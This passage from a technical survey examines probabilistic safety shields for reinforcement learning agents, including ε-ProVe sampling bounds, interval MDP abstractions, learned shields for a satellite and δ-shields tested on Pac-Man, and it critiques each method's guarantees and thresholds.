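This method resembles the refinement of a three-valued game, except in which verdicts are certain. In the game, winning and losing verdicts are proved, while an unknown state could be either. Here, an undecided box definitely contains both safe inputs and violations, because the sample includes at least one of each, but a box is declared safe or unsafe only because all its sampled points agreed. In Marzari and colleagues' toy example, two points are enough to declare a whole square safe.

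The sample also gives an estimate for each undecided box. If 700 of 3,500 points are violations, the unsafe share is probably about 20%. ε-ProVe doesn't use this count, and its guarantee covers only the boxes it has classified. To report an unsafe share for the undecided boxes, one would have to keep the counts and compute a confidence interval that allows for violations in the sample, such as Clopper–Pearson.

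### The tolerance limit

The bound for runs without a failure carries over to boxes, with points in place of runs. If n random points in a box are all safe, then with confidence 1 − α at least a fraction R of the box is safe, where Rⁿ = α. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.01,

R = 0.01^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.9954,

so at most about 0.46% of the box is unsafe.

Marzari and colleagues derive this bound from a more general theorem on tolerance limits, published by the statistician Samuel Wilks in 1942. (They write α for the confidence itself, which is 1 − α here.) Let V be the share of the box where the network's output is at least as high as the lowest output in the sample. For a continuous output, V behaves like the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, which gives

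P(V ≥ R) = n ∫ xⁿ⁻¹ dx from R to 1 = 1 − Rⁿ.

If the lowest sampled output is safe, everything in that share is safe. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network, the number of inputs or the distribution of the outputs, so a network with 22 inputs needs no more points per box than one with two.

### Thousands of boxes

Even if each box's bound holds with at least 99% probability, the probability that every bound in the list holds can be much lower. With 100 independent boxes, it can be as low as 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With 1,000, it can be as low as 0.004%, and up to ten of the bounds may be wrong on average.

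The remedy is the one for testing many candidate shields: divide the permitted error among the boxes. With 1,000 points in each of 1,000 boxes and 99% confidence for the whole list, each box gets an error probability of 0.00001, and the bound on its unsafe share rises from 0.46% to 1.1%. To keep R fixed instead, one needs about

n = ln(m/α) / ln(1/R)

points per box for m boxes. At R = 99.5% and 99.9% confidence, a single box needs about 1,380 points and 10,000 boxes need about 3,220 each. Marzari and colleagues read off a similar figure, 3,250, and use 3,500 in their experiments.

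Their theorem lets m be the number of boxes the tool returns, which can be too low because the tool can wrongly accept any box it tests, including boxes it goes on to split. They allow up to 18 splits. If that means 18 in succession, the loop could test about 524,000 boxes, and 3,500 points would guarantee only 98.7% confidence in the worst case. About 4,000 points would restore 99.9%. They also mention setting m to the maximum possible number of splits, which would nearly solve the problem.

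### Comparison with exact verification

Marzari and colleagues tested three kinds of network: small ones with two inputs, robot navigation networks with 22 inputs, and ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark for avoiding collisions between aircraft. They set R to 99.5% and overall confidence to 99.9%, used 3,500 points per box, and ran the experiments on an Apple M2 chip. They could compute the safe share exactly only for the small networks, so they estimated it for the others from a million random points.

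| Network | Boxes listed as safe | Safe share listed | Time | Reference share | Reference method and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, no. 20 | 335 | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1% | Exact, 234 min |
| Two inputs, no. 56 | 251 | 43.69% | 0.3 s | 44.46% | Exact, 196 min |
| Navigation, no. 1 | 545 | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59% | Sampling, 0.6 s |
| Navigation, no. 3 | 845 | 52.95% | 75.5 s | 55.93% | Sampling, 0.4 s |
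| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25% | Sampling, 0.6 s |
| ACAS Xu 3.3 | 1 | 100% | 0.4 s | 100% | Sampling, 0.5 s |

Plain sampling is much faster if only the overall share matters, but it doesn't show where the safe inputs are. Across all the networks, the listed share averaged 1.27% below the reference, in relative terms. For two networks where ε-ProVe listed the whole domain as safe, the formal verifier VeriNet confirmed there were no violations.

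On ACAS Xu 2.1, the tool left 2.53% of the domain off its list, but only about 0.75% of the domain was unsafe. If the listed boxes contain almost no violations, roughly 70% of the omitted volume was safe, and a shield that blocked every unlisted input would block that safe volume too.

The most direct test of the guarantee used a third two-input network. An exact counter checked all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had listed as safe and found violations in two of them, with unsafe shares of 0.031% and 0.0488%. Marzari and colleagues compare these figures with a permitted share of 0.05%, but R = 99.5% permits 0.5%, so both shares were less than a tenth of the limit. It is unsurprising that ε-ProVe missed these violations, because a box that is 0.0488% unsafe yields 3,500 sampled points with no violation about 18% of the time. The larger of the two boxes covered less than 0.002% of the input square.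 Boxes this small come from repeated splitting, which happens near the border between safe and unsafe inputs.

The theorem also guarantees that the list covers much of the safe region, but this guarantee is far weaker. If the safe region divides into boxes whose sides are at least k times the minimum length, the tool lists at least ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of it, where d is the number of inputs. For k = 10, that is 64% with two inputs and 0.7% with 22. The guarantee also requires the smallest box to take up more than a fraction 1 − R of the domain. In the experiments, 1 − R is 0.5%, but a box takes up only 0.0004% after 18 halvings, so the guarantee doesn't apply. This affects only how much of the safe region the tool finds, and the experiments suggest that it finds most of it.

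### The case for sampling

Marzari and colleagues argue for a probabilistic answer because exact counting is intractable. Deciding whether a box contains any violation is NP-complete. Counting the violations is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. A complete list of safe regions would immediately give the count, so producing the list is at least as hard. Unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the count within a constant factor. These are worst-case results, but the exact counter took three or four hours on networks with two inputs, which suggests that the difficulty also arises in practice.

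Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, make the same case and address a practical weakness of ε-ProVe, whose single tree of splits can break the safe region into so many boxes that the computer runs out of memory. Their tool, RF-ProVe, trains several randomised decision trees on labelled inputs and extracts the boxes that look entirely safe. If a box doesn't already contain enough safe points for the tolerance limit, RF-ProVe draws new points and discards the box if any of them fails. According to Marzari and colleagues, tools that produce regions with a proof that every input is safe still scale poorly.

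The hardness results are a good reason to sample, but not to measure by volume. Wilks's theorem works for any distribution of points, so it could also bound the unsafe share of the inputs an agent actually meets, with one point taken from each independent run. Like entry frequencies, that bound would hold only for the policy used in those runs.

### Volume and visits

A small share of volume can still be easy to reach, especially with many inputs. In a box with 22 inputs, a smaller box that spans 78% of each input's range takes up about 0.4% of the volume, because 0.78²² is about 0.004. A box that ε-ProVe lists as safe could contain an unsafe region of that size without violating the guarantee.

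An agent can also meet the same rare input repeatedly. Marzari's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, describes a trained robot that usually reached its target but got stuck in an endless loop of alternating movements at one input configuration. Adding an obstacle changed its sensor readings enough to free it. Such inputs can make up nearly all of a run while taking up almost no volume. The ten doomed states among 1,000 posed the same problem.

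An adversary is even worse, because they search for small changes to an input that make the network give a wrong output, and a single violation is enough. A 99.5% safe share limits how often a random input fails, but not how often a deliberate search succeeds.

### The unsafe share as a training penalty

Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the unsafe share to train an agent. They call it the violation value, and define it as the fraction of a region in which the policy chooses an action it should avoid. Training penalizes the agent for a high value, but nothing blocks the action, so this method is not a shield either.

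Marzari's thesis explains the method in detail. When the robot collides with something, the program builds a small box around the sensor readings from just before the collision. The property for this box is that the robot should not repeat the action that caused the collision. The program merges similar boxes, samples inputs from them and calculates the fraction at which the network still chooses the forbidden action. If it does so at one of two sampled inputs, the violation value is 0.5. The boxes are therefore based on states the agent actually reached before collisions, but every input within a box still counts equally.

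A mixed region needs a different sample size from a clean one. To estimate the share within an error θ at confidence 1 − δ, the thesis requires

m ≥ (3/θ²) · ln(2/δ)

points, or about 6,360 for an error of five percentage points at 99% confidence. This is generous, since Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee with 1,060. Either way, five points is a wide margin for a policy that is already good. The thesis acknowledges that the method is inefficient when the true share is very small.

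The estimates were accurate for policies that still made many mistakes. For ten navigation models saved at random points during training, an exact tool found a mean violation value of 76.53% in 2 minutes 37 seconds. Sampling 10,000 points gave 76.17% in 0.06 seconds.

Marzari then compared agents trained with this penalty to agents trained with a fixed penalty for each collision and to three other safe-training methods, over ten runs each. With fixed obstacles, an exact check of the best trained models against three hand-written properties gave a mean violation value of 1.01% for the new method, 2.93% for the fixed penalty and between 1.08% and 1.14% for the other three. In an environment new to the agents, the new method averaged 8.8 goals and 1.8 collisions, while the fixed penalty averaged 8.4 goals and 2.4 collisions. The difference in collisions is modest given the spread between runs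 (standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.5). Marzari offers no provable guarantee during training and calls formal verification crucial before deployment.

Marzari's thesis also treats the unsafe share of a region as if it measured how often the robot meets unsafe inputs. With fixed obstacles, the new method's sampled violation value was about 4.5 percentage points lower than the fixed penalty's, which Marzari converts into 1,350 fewer collisions by taking 4.5% of 10,000 sampled points for each of three properties. But these points are sampled inputs at which the network would have chosen the wrong action, and the robot may never have met any of them. In the same experiment, all the methods had similar numbers of collisions at the end of training, despite clearly different violation values. Marzari takes this as evidence that collision counts miss something about safety. That may be right, but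 the result also means that the unsafe share was a poor guide to how often the robot collided.

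## Interval abstractions: upper and lower bounds on the risk of every abstract state

For each transition between abstract states, an interval abstraction records a range of probabilities wide enough to cover every concrete state in the abstract state where the transition starts. These ranges give a lower and an upper bound on the violation probability. The upper bound holds even if the agent always enters an abstract state at its most dangerous concrete state. Neither bound requires weighting the concrete states, whereas the unsafe share of a box weights every input in it equally.

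### The interval MDP

An interval MDP is an MDP with ranges in place of exact transition probabilities. Dutreix, Huh and Coogan (2020), in *Abstraction-based Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Omega-Regular Objectives*, call it a bounded-parameter MDP and use it for systems with continuous states, which they divide into cells. For cells q and q′ and an action a, the two ends of the range must satisfy

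low(q, a, q′) ≤ P(x moves to q′ under a) ≤ high(q, a, q′) for every point x in q.

The range can be wide even when the system is deterministic. Suppose positions on a line fall into cells of length 0.1, and an action moves everything exactly 0.45 to the right. From the cell between 0 and 0.1, a point at 0.02 misses the cell between 0.5 and 0.6, while a point at 0.08 lands in it. The range for this transition is therefore 0 to 1. Equal weights would give 50%, although the true probability for each point is either 0 or 1.

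To get from these ranges to a risk, treat the choice of probabilities within them as an opponent's move. Let U(q, h) be the upper bound on minimal risk over h steps and L(q, h) the lower bound. Both are 1 if q is bad, and 0 if q is not bad and no steps remain. In all other cases

U(q, h) = min over a of max over p of Σ p(q′) · U(q′, h − 1),

L(q, h) = min over a of min over p of Σ p(q′) · L(q′, h − 1),

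where p runs over all probability distributions that fit the ranges for q and a.

The proof is by induction on h. Suppose the bounds for h − 1 steps hold at every point. For any point x in q, the true distribution over next cells is one of the candidates p. So the action that attains U keeps the risk from x at or below U, and no action can reduce it below L. The recursion for U also produces a policy, which takes the minimising action in each cell.

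The worst p is easy to find. Each successor first gets its lowest probability. The remaining probability then goes to the riskiest successor up to its upper limit, then to the next riskiest, and so on until none is left. For L, the remaining probability goes to the least risky successors first.

### A three-state example

A vehicle approaches an obstacle. The abstract state Clear is proved safe, Crash is bad, and Near lies between them. In Near, the vehicle can brake or coast:

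| Action | To Crash | To Near | To Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.02–0.06 | 0.10–0.30 | 0.60–0.90 |
| Coast | 0–0.20 | 0.20–0.50 | 0.40–0.70 |

For braking, the lowest probabilities add up to 0.72, which leaves 0.28. In the worst case, 0.04 of this goes to Crash, 0.20 to Near and the remaining 0.04 to Clear, so their probabilities are 0.06, 0.30 and 0.64. In the best case, all of it goes to Clear, and the probabilities are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.88. The same procedure for coasting gives 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40 in the worst case, and 0, 0.30 and 0.70 in the best.

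Braking attains the upper bound for Near, which is 0.06 for one step, 0.06 + 0.30 × 0.06 = 0.078 for two and about 0.083 for three. The bound approaches 0.06/0.70, or about 0.086, as the horizon grows. The lower bound is 0 at every horizon, because coasting might never lead to a crash.

Suppose the vehicle takes one action and then follows the safest policy without a time limit. The risk is between 2% and 8.6% if it brakes first, and between 0% and 23.4% if it coasts first. These ranges overlap, so they do not show which action is safer.

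The recursion approaches its limit from below, so stopping early gives a number that is too small. After two rounds it gives 7.8%, which is not an upper bound for longer runs. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a test. A guess is a valid upper bound if one more round of the recursion does not raise it in any state. For Near, a guess of 9% passes because the next round gives 8.7%, but a guess of 8% fails because the next round gives 8.4%.

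### Three verdicts from one threshold

Write λ for the risk threshold, since ε usually stands for an error margin in this work. The two bounds bring back the three verdicts of the abstract game:

- Accept an action if its upper bound is at most λ.
- Reject it if its lower bound exceeds λ.
- Otherwise the action is still unresolved.

With λ = 0.25, the shield allows both braking and coasting. With λ = 0.10, it allows braking, but coasting is unresolved. With λ = 0.05, both are unresolved, and with λ = 0.01, the shield can reject braking, but coasting remains unresolved.

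In the game, a losing state could carry less risk than an unresolved state that the shield allowed. This cannot happen here, because the same scale applies to every state. "Unresolved" now has the narrower meaning that the risk may lie on either side of λ, and tighter ranges could show which.

Until the bounds show whether an action's risk is within the limit, the shield still has to allow or block it. In their 2026 paper on adaptive shields, Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action with a risk between 10% and 30% and a limit of 20%. A robust shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower bound and allows it, which gives up the guarantee that the risk stays within the limit.

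### Game-based abstraction

An abstracted MDP leaves open both which action the controller takes and which concrete state the system is in. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, assign these two choices to separate players. One player picks a concrete state inside the abstract state, the other picks an action available there, and chance determines the next abstract state. The resulting risk is a lower bound on the minimal risk if both players minimise it, and an upper bound if the player who picks the concrete state maximises it instead.

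Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010), in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, show why it matters to separate the two kinds of choice. In a seven-state example, the true minimum probability of reaching the target is 0.15. Their game bounds it between 0 and 0.5, whereas an ordinary MDP that mixes the choices gives only 0 to 1. They also prove that a finer partition never loosens the bounds.

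The bounds can be tight even when the abstraction is small. Kattenbelt and colleagues reduced a model of Zeroconf, a protocol that lets devices choose their own network addresses, from 838,905 states to 881. The abstraction gave bounds of 8.11 and 8.22 seconds on the minimum expected completion time, and the exact value was 8.14.

The order of moves in the game differs from that in an interval MDP. Suppose an abstract state has two members, and turning left is fatal in one while turning right is fatal in the other. In the interval MDP, the controller chooses an action before the opponent picks the member, so the upper bound is 1. In the game, the controller sees the member first, so the upper bound is 0. This tighter bound is useful only if the fallback policy can also see the concrete state.

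*MeGARA* (Braitling, Ferrer Fioriti and colleagues, 2014) uses a "menu-based" abstraction for part of the model. The choice of action comes first in this abstraction, as in the interval MDP, and it can have exponentially fewer transitions than a game-based abstraction.

### Splitting cells to close the gap

If the two bounds are too far apart, the natural remedy is to split some abstract states and recompute the bounds. Braitling and colleagues look for abstract states in which the policies behind the lower and upper bounds make different choices, and split those states accordingly.

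Dutreix and colleagues score every cell. Their aim is to maximise the probability of meeting a specification, so high numbers are good. In one of their examples, three actions have these ranges:

- a₁: 0.5 to 0.8
- a₂: 0 to 0.7
- a₃: 0 to 0.45

The controller picks a₁, which has the best lower bound. Action a₃ can't do better than a₁, so the algorithm drops a₃ for this cell and any cells later split from it. Action a₂ might reach 0.7, so a₁ could be worse than a₂ by up to 0.2. Refinement continues until this possible loss is below a target in every cell.

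The uncertainty behind a cell's large possible loss may come from further along the path, so that cell is not always the one to split. For each cell whose possible loss is above the target, the algorithm goes through every cell the system might visit from there. It multiplies the probability of reaching the visited cell by the difference between that cell's best-case and worst-case transition probabilities, and adds the result to the visited cell's score. It then splits the highest-scoring cells in half along their longest side.

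Dutreix and colleagues tested this on a two-variable model of a switch with two stable states, with a target of 0.30. Specification 1 requires the system to stay in a region for at least two more steps after entering it. Specification 2 combines conditions on visits to three regions.

| Inputs | Specification | Time | Final cells | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five fixed values | 1 | 13 h 27 min | 18,418 | 0.30 |
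| Five fixed values | 2 | 38 min | 7,711 | 0.30 |
| Continuous | 1 | 22 h 32 min, stopped by hand | 16,079 | 0.87 |
| Continuous | 2 | 73 h, stopped by hand | 24,607 | 0.78 |

These are long running times for two variables, and a possible loss of 0.30 is a poor match for a shield with a threshold of 0.05. The refinement also has no proof of convergence.

A shield would need tighter bounds only where the range of possible risks contains the threshold λ, though. At λ = 0.05, a risk between 0% and 4% is already acceptable, and one between 30% and 90% is already too high. Refining only the cells whose range contains λ could stop much sooner, unless many cells have a risk close to λ.

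### A shield for unknown dynamics

In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) build an interval MDP for a system whose equations are unknown. They assume that the next state is f(x, a) plus bounded random noise, that the unknown f satisfies a smoothness condition, and that they have a set of observed single steps. Deep kernel learning, which combines a neural network with Gaussian process regression, predicts f from these data with an error margin that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

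The ranges have to absorb three sources of uncertainty:

- **Noise.** Reed and Lahijanian divide the possible noise values into chunks of known probability.
- **Grid error.** For each chunk, they move the whole cell at once under the learned dynamics, so its image contains the predicted landing place of every member.
- **Model error.** A chunk counts towards the lower probability of reaching q′ only if the image fits inside q′ after they shrink q′ by the error margin. It counts towards the upper probability if the image touches q′ after they expand q′ by the same margin.

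They then widen the range a little further, in case the error margin itself is wrong.

This last correction mixes two kinds of uncertainty. If the learned model is wrong about a cell, it is wrong on every visit, but the formula treats the error as if it were drawn independently at each step. The formula also gives every step a small upper probability of landing in a bad state, and over an unlimited run even one in a billion per step brings the upper bound on the risk to 1. The guarantee is therefore meaningful only for runs much shorter than 1/δ steps. A tiny δ makes this a mild restriction and widens the margin only slightly, because the margin grows no faster than the square root of ln(2/δ).

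### Removing actions

The shield has to limit the risk of every policy it permits, so Reed and Lahijanian replace the minimum over actions with a maximum:

V(q) = max over permitted a of max over p of Σ p(q′) · V(q′).

The algorithm works as follows:

- Permit every action everywhere, and set V to 1 in bad cells and 0 in all others.
- Remove every action whose worst-case sum reaches λ. If a cell would have no actions left, keep the least risky one.
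- After a removal, reset V and start again with the remaining actions. Otherwise update V, and repeat until it stops changing.

If the final V(q) is below λ, every policy that the shield permits has a violation probability below λ from q. This bound covers the risk that builds up over repeated choices, which a check on one decision at a time does not. Reed and Lahijanian state the theorem for policies that act the same way throughout a cell. But V is computed using the worst permitted action at every step, so the same induction also covers policies that act differently at different points in a cell.

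They call the resulting shield maximally permissive, which is true only in a limited sense. Suppose the agent can take a 3% risk now and another 3% risk later, and λ is 5%. The combined risk is 5.9%, so the algorithm removes the earlier option. Removing the later one would have been just as safe, and some agents would have preferred it.

### Results on test systems and a satellite

All the experiments used λ = 0.05. For a two-dimensional system, building the abstraction from 1,000 data points per action took about 16 minutes, and computing the shield took less than a second. Reed and Lahijanian ran a million simulations of 1,000 steps in each of three environments and saw no violations. The formula for clean runs therefore puts the risk below 4.6 in a million at 99% confidence, although the shield allows up to 5%. The noise was at most 0.01 in a domain four units wide, so a positive threshold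 probably made little difference.

The second system was an Earth-observing satellite with 35 actions, in a simulator approved for flight work. It failed if its battery charge dropped below 20% or its reaction wheels, which turn the satellite, spun too fast. The abstraction had 51,450 states over six variables and took 17 hours to build, and the shield took another four and a half minutes.

For 59.6% of the abstract states, Reed and Lahijanian could guarantee safety over the next two one-minute steps. For 20.4%, they could not guarantee it with any action. The rest are presumably the states they labelled unsafe from the start. They compute no lower bounds on the risk, so the 20.4% may be dangerous or the ranges may be too wide.

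In simulation, 1,000 satellites chose actions at random for ten orbits. All of them survived with the shield, but without it every one failed early, usually from loss of power. The shield's guarantee covers only two minutes at a time, and survival over ten orbits is a test result for one random policy. The 1,000 shielded runs without a failure put that policy's risk of failure below about 0.46% per ten orbits.

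A short lookahead can miss much of the risk. Brorholt and colleagues built a "crossroads" test in which an agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding, risky one, then follows it for 100 steps. With a threshold of 5%, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes when the lookahead was 75 steps or fewer, and in none when it was 100 steps.

When Reed and Lahijanian required a satellite to stay safe forever, the algorithm found no safe action in any state, so the interval method was as restrictive here as the yes/no approach can be. They suspect that their choice of variables is the cause, because the normalised wheel speeds do not show the direction of spin.

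### Handing over control for good

An upper bound can also support a guarantee for a whole run without an extra search through the permitted policies. The condition is that the agent may leave the proved region only once. Let W be the set of states proved safe, and let F be a fallback policy, such as the one that attains U. Write B(s, a) for an upper bound on the violation probability if the agent takes action a in state s and F makes every later decision. The agent starts in W, and the shield follows these rules:

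- Allow any action that is proved to stay in W.
- If the agent proposes an unproved action with B(s, a) ≤ λ, allow it and give F control for the rest of the run.
- Replace any other action with one that is proved to stay in W.

No violation can occur before the first unproved action, because the run has stayed in W until then. Wherever the agent takes that action, the risk from then on is at most λ. So

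P(violation) = P(the agent takes an unproved action) × P(violation, given that it does) ≤ λ.

The bound holds even if the agent chooses the time and place with full knowledge of the shield, because it applies to every concrete state in the group, unlike an average over them.

The argument fails if the agent gets control back. If F returns the system to W and the agent then resumes, each new excursion can carry a risk of λ. With λ = 5%, fourteen of them can bring the total risk to 51%. If the agent resumes while the system is still outside W, the bound does not cover the first excursion either, because it holds only if F makes all the remaining decisions.

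In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) let the agent keep control. They deliberately ignore past risk to keep the computation tractable. Their shield ensures that a sufficiently safe continuation exists from each state, which is a weaker guarantee than limiting the risk of the whole run to λ. A simple compromise is to permit n excursions, each with a threshold of λ/n, with F in control until the system is back in W. The total risk is then at most λ, but with λ = 5% and ten excursions, the threshold for each is only 0.5%.

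Permanent handover heavily restricts a learning agent. A drone could enter the gap between two buildings once, and then a policy designed only for safety would take over, perhaps landing the drone immediately. The agent would learn little about what lies beyond its first unproved action. The bound also applies per run, so 1,000 training runs with λ = 1% could still produce ten violations on average.

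### The price of the bounds

Small errors in the ranges grow with the horizon. If the upper probability of a crash is 0.1 percentage points too high at every step, a system with no risk appears to have a 9.5% risk over 100 steps. The shield would block it at λ = 5%. Finer cells reduce this error, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Ranges learned from data add a second source of width. Galesloot and colleagues start from a fixed set of recorded runs and assume that they know which transitions exist. For an action seen N times in a state, they take an estimate of each transition probability and add and subtract

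η = √(ln(2/δ′) / 2N),

where δ′ is the total permitted error δ divided by the number of transitions. With 10,000 transitions and 99% confidence for the whole model, δ′ is one in a million. A thousand observations of an action then give a margin of 8.5 percentage points, which is already more than a threshold of 5%. A margin of one point takes about 72,500 observations for every pair of state and action.

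This formula is Hoeffding's inequality, which is much looser than the Clopper–Pearson interval for rare events. Galesloot and colleagues note that tighter methods exist and say they chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity.

When the ranges are wide, a robust shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would narrow them. Brorholt and colleagues found this in practice, because their shield could not distinguish an action known to be risky from one with too little data. They therefore ignore the shield in 5% of steps and pick at random from all actions, which speeds up learning but leaves those steps unprotected.

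Caution did not always make the final policy safer either. In an aircraft-avoidance task, the default robust shield produced policies that were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first found a mediocre route, and the shield then kept it there because less explored routes had wider intervals. The intervals in this version have no statistical guarantee, so the result does not contradict the theory.

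Using the point estimates alone to avoid the problem would be a mistake. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show experimentally that shields based on point estimates can violate the safety requirement. Their shield uses learned sets of probabilities, and the agent's rewards improve as the number of samples grows.

Other recent work reduces the number of ranges or the assumptions behind them:

- *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) learns an interval MDP from noisy observations of single steps, without access to the noise values themselves.
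- *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers linear systems with known equations and unknown noise. With enough sampled trajectories, every transition is either impossible or has a lower probability above zero.
- *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) bounds each coordinate of the next state separately. If an action can lead to ten intervals in each of six dimensions, this takes 60 ranges instead of a million. The coordinates must be independent given the current state and action, and someone must know how fast the probabilities can change from point to point.

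The ranges must also cover the error that the grid introduces, or the guarantee holds only for the finite model. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that cannot observe their state exactly, leaves this error out, so its guarantees apply only to the finite models behind the shield. Connecting them to a continuous system would take a separate step.

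Even when the ranges cover everything, those learned from data hold only with confidence 1 − δ. If they fail, the risk could be as high as 1. A permanent handover therefore bounds the violation probability, taken over the randomness of both the data and the run, by λ + δ. Brorholt and colleagues' statistically guaranteed version used λ = 5% and δ = 10%. With those settings, even a permanent handover would guarantee only a violation probability of at most 15%, and 10 points of that would come from the chance that the learned ranges fail.

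## Pac-Man and traffic lights: exact probabilities in an approximate model

Most probabilistic shields use a single probability for each transition, usually estimated from data, rather than a range. They calculate the risk of each action exactly from these probabilities, although the model itself may be rough. This approach goes back to the δ-shield, which *Shielded Decision-Making in MDPs* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced and *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) revised. Their main test case is the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it.

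### A model of the ghosts

The shield has to limit the probability that a ghost catches Pac-Man, so it needs to know how ghosts move. Jansen and colleagues watch each ghost in small mazes and divide the positions around it into zones, such as near or far and north or south. For each junction, they count how often the ghost takes each corridor while Pac-Man is in a given zone. If the ghost took corridor e on h(e, c) occasions with Pac-Man in zone c, the model gives that choice the probability

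h(e, c) / Σ h(e′, c),

where the sum runs over all corridors e′ that leave the junction.

Each zone is an abstract state with an assumed distribution over its members. Suppose a ghost turns towards Pac-Man 90% of the time from one cell away and 50% of the time from four cells away, and both distances count as "near". If a quarter of the "near" observations came from one cell away and the rest from four, the model assigns 60% to both, which underestimates the danger when the ghost is closest. The 60% also depends on how Pac-Man played during data collection, and a policy that passes closer to the ghosts would face the 90% probability more often.

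The safety model contains the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and whose turn it is, but not the dots. Each dot can be present or eaten, so including it would double the number of states. In one maze, leaving out the dots reduces the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². This loses nothing relevant to safety as long as the ghosts ignore the dots, and the reward can stay unknown until learning starts.

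Even 10¹² states are too many to analyse together. Jansen and colleagues therefore build a separate small model around each decision and ignore ghosts too far away to matter. They also calculate the risk from each ghost separately and combine the results as if the ghosts were independent.

This last shortcut can underestimate the risk, because it calculates the best escape from each ghost separately and there may be no single policy that achieves all of these escapes. Suppose Pac-Man is in a long corridor with a ghost approaching from each end. Running right avoids the left ghost and running left avoids the right one, so each calculation can give a risk of 0, which makes the combined risk 0 too, even though Pac-Man can't run both ways at once. When the ghosts move independently, the combined figure is never above the true minimal risk, so any error makes the state look safer than it is.

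### The δ rule

Write m(s) for the minimal risk from state s, and r(s, a) for the risk if the agent takes action a first and then plays as safely as possible. A program called a probabilistic model checker computes these numbers from the model. The 2020 shield allows an action if

δ · r(s, a) ≤ m(s),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0, the shield blocks nothing. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has a move.

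The rule becomes much stricter if some action has no risk, because m(s) is then 0 and any positive δ blocks every action with a positive risk. A δ of 0.001 is then as strict as a δ of 1. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) reports this effect on its benchmarks, all of which had a risk-free policy.

At the other extreme, the shield blocks nothing in a state where m(s) is at least δ, because no risk can exceed 1. With δ = 0.5, the shield lets Pac-Man walk straight into a ghost if his safest move carries a 50% risk. The rule is therefore strictest when a perfectly safe move exists and can offer no protection when every move is dangerous.

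A small change in the ghost data can also make the shield more permissive when the state becomes more dangerous. Suppose the safest move has a risk of 0 because nobody has seen the ghost turn around there, and another move has a risk of 1%. The shield blocks the second move. If the ghost then turns around once in 500 observations, the risk of the safest move rises to 0.2%. With δ = 0.1, the shield now allows risks of up to 2%, so it no longer blocks the second move.

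### Relative, additive and absolute thresholds

The formula above compares risks, but the 2018 version compares probabilities of staying safe. It allows an action if its probability of staying safe is at least δ times the highest available. The introduction to the 2020 paper describes an additive threshold, which limits how much an action may increase the risk. An absolute threshold allows any action with a risk of at most ε, regardless of the other actions.

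These rules can give very different results, as the largest risk that each one accepts shows:

| Risk of the safest action | Ratio of risks, δ = 0.5 | Increase in risk of at most 0.05 | Ratio of safety probabilities, δ = 0.95 | Absolute, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 2% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| 4% | 8% | 9% | 8.8% | 5% |
| 20% | 40% | 25% | 24% | No action passes |
| 60% | 100% | 65% | 62% | No action passes |

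The additive rule and the ratio of safety probabilities behave almost alike here. Both allow some risk even when a risk-free action exists, and both still work in dangerous states. The ratio of risks behaves differently, although it has the same name and symbol as the 2018 rule.

With an absolute threshold, even an agent that never breaks the rule can reach a deadlock, a state in which the shield allows no action. For example, an action with a 5% risk might have a 10% chance of leading to a state where every action carries a 50% risk. With ε = 0.05, the agent may take that action, and one time in ten it will then have no allowed action. Jansen and colleagues chose a relative rule partly to avoid such deadlocks.

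The later tool *TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) computes shields with either an absolute or a relative threshold on the probability of staying safe. An absolute threshold of 0.9 accepts risks up to 10% everywhere, while a relative threshold of 0.9 accepts risks up to 28% if the safest action has a 20% risk.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes the program's current Python version, which uses an absolute threshold on the risk. If no action passes, its pre-shield, which lists the allowed actions in advance, falls back to the least risky ones. In the table's 20% row, it would allow only actions with a 20% risk, whereas the ratio of risks allows up to 40%. This seems a better default than the δ rule, since it permits some risk in safe states and only the unavoidable minimum in dangerous ones. But because of the fallback,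 the threshold doesn't cap the risk of every action the agent takes.

Pranger and Könighofer also call their threshold δ, which could be confused with the δ in the 2020 rule. Their example sets δ to 0.05, meaning a risk of at most 5%. In the 2020 rule, the same value would allow an action 20 times as risky as the safest one.

### Looking ten steps ahead

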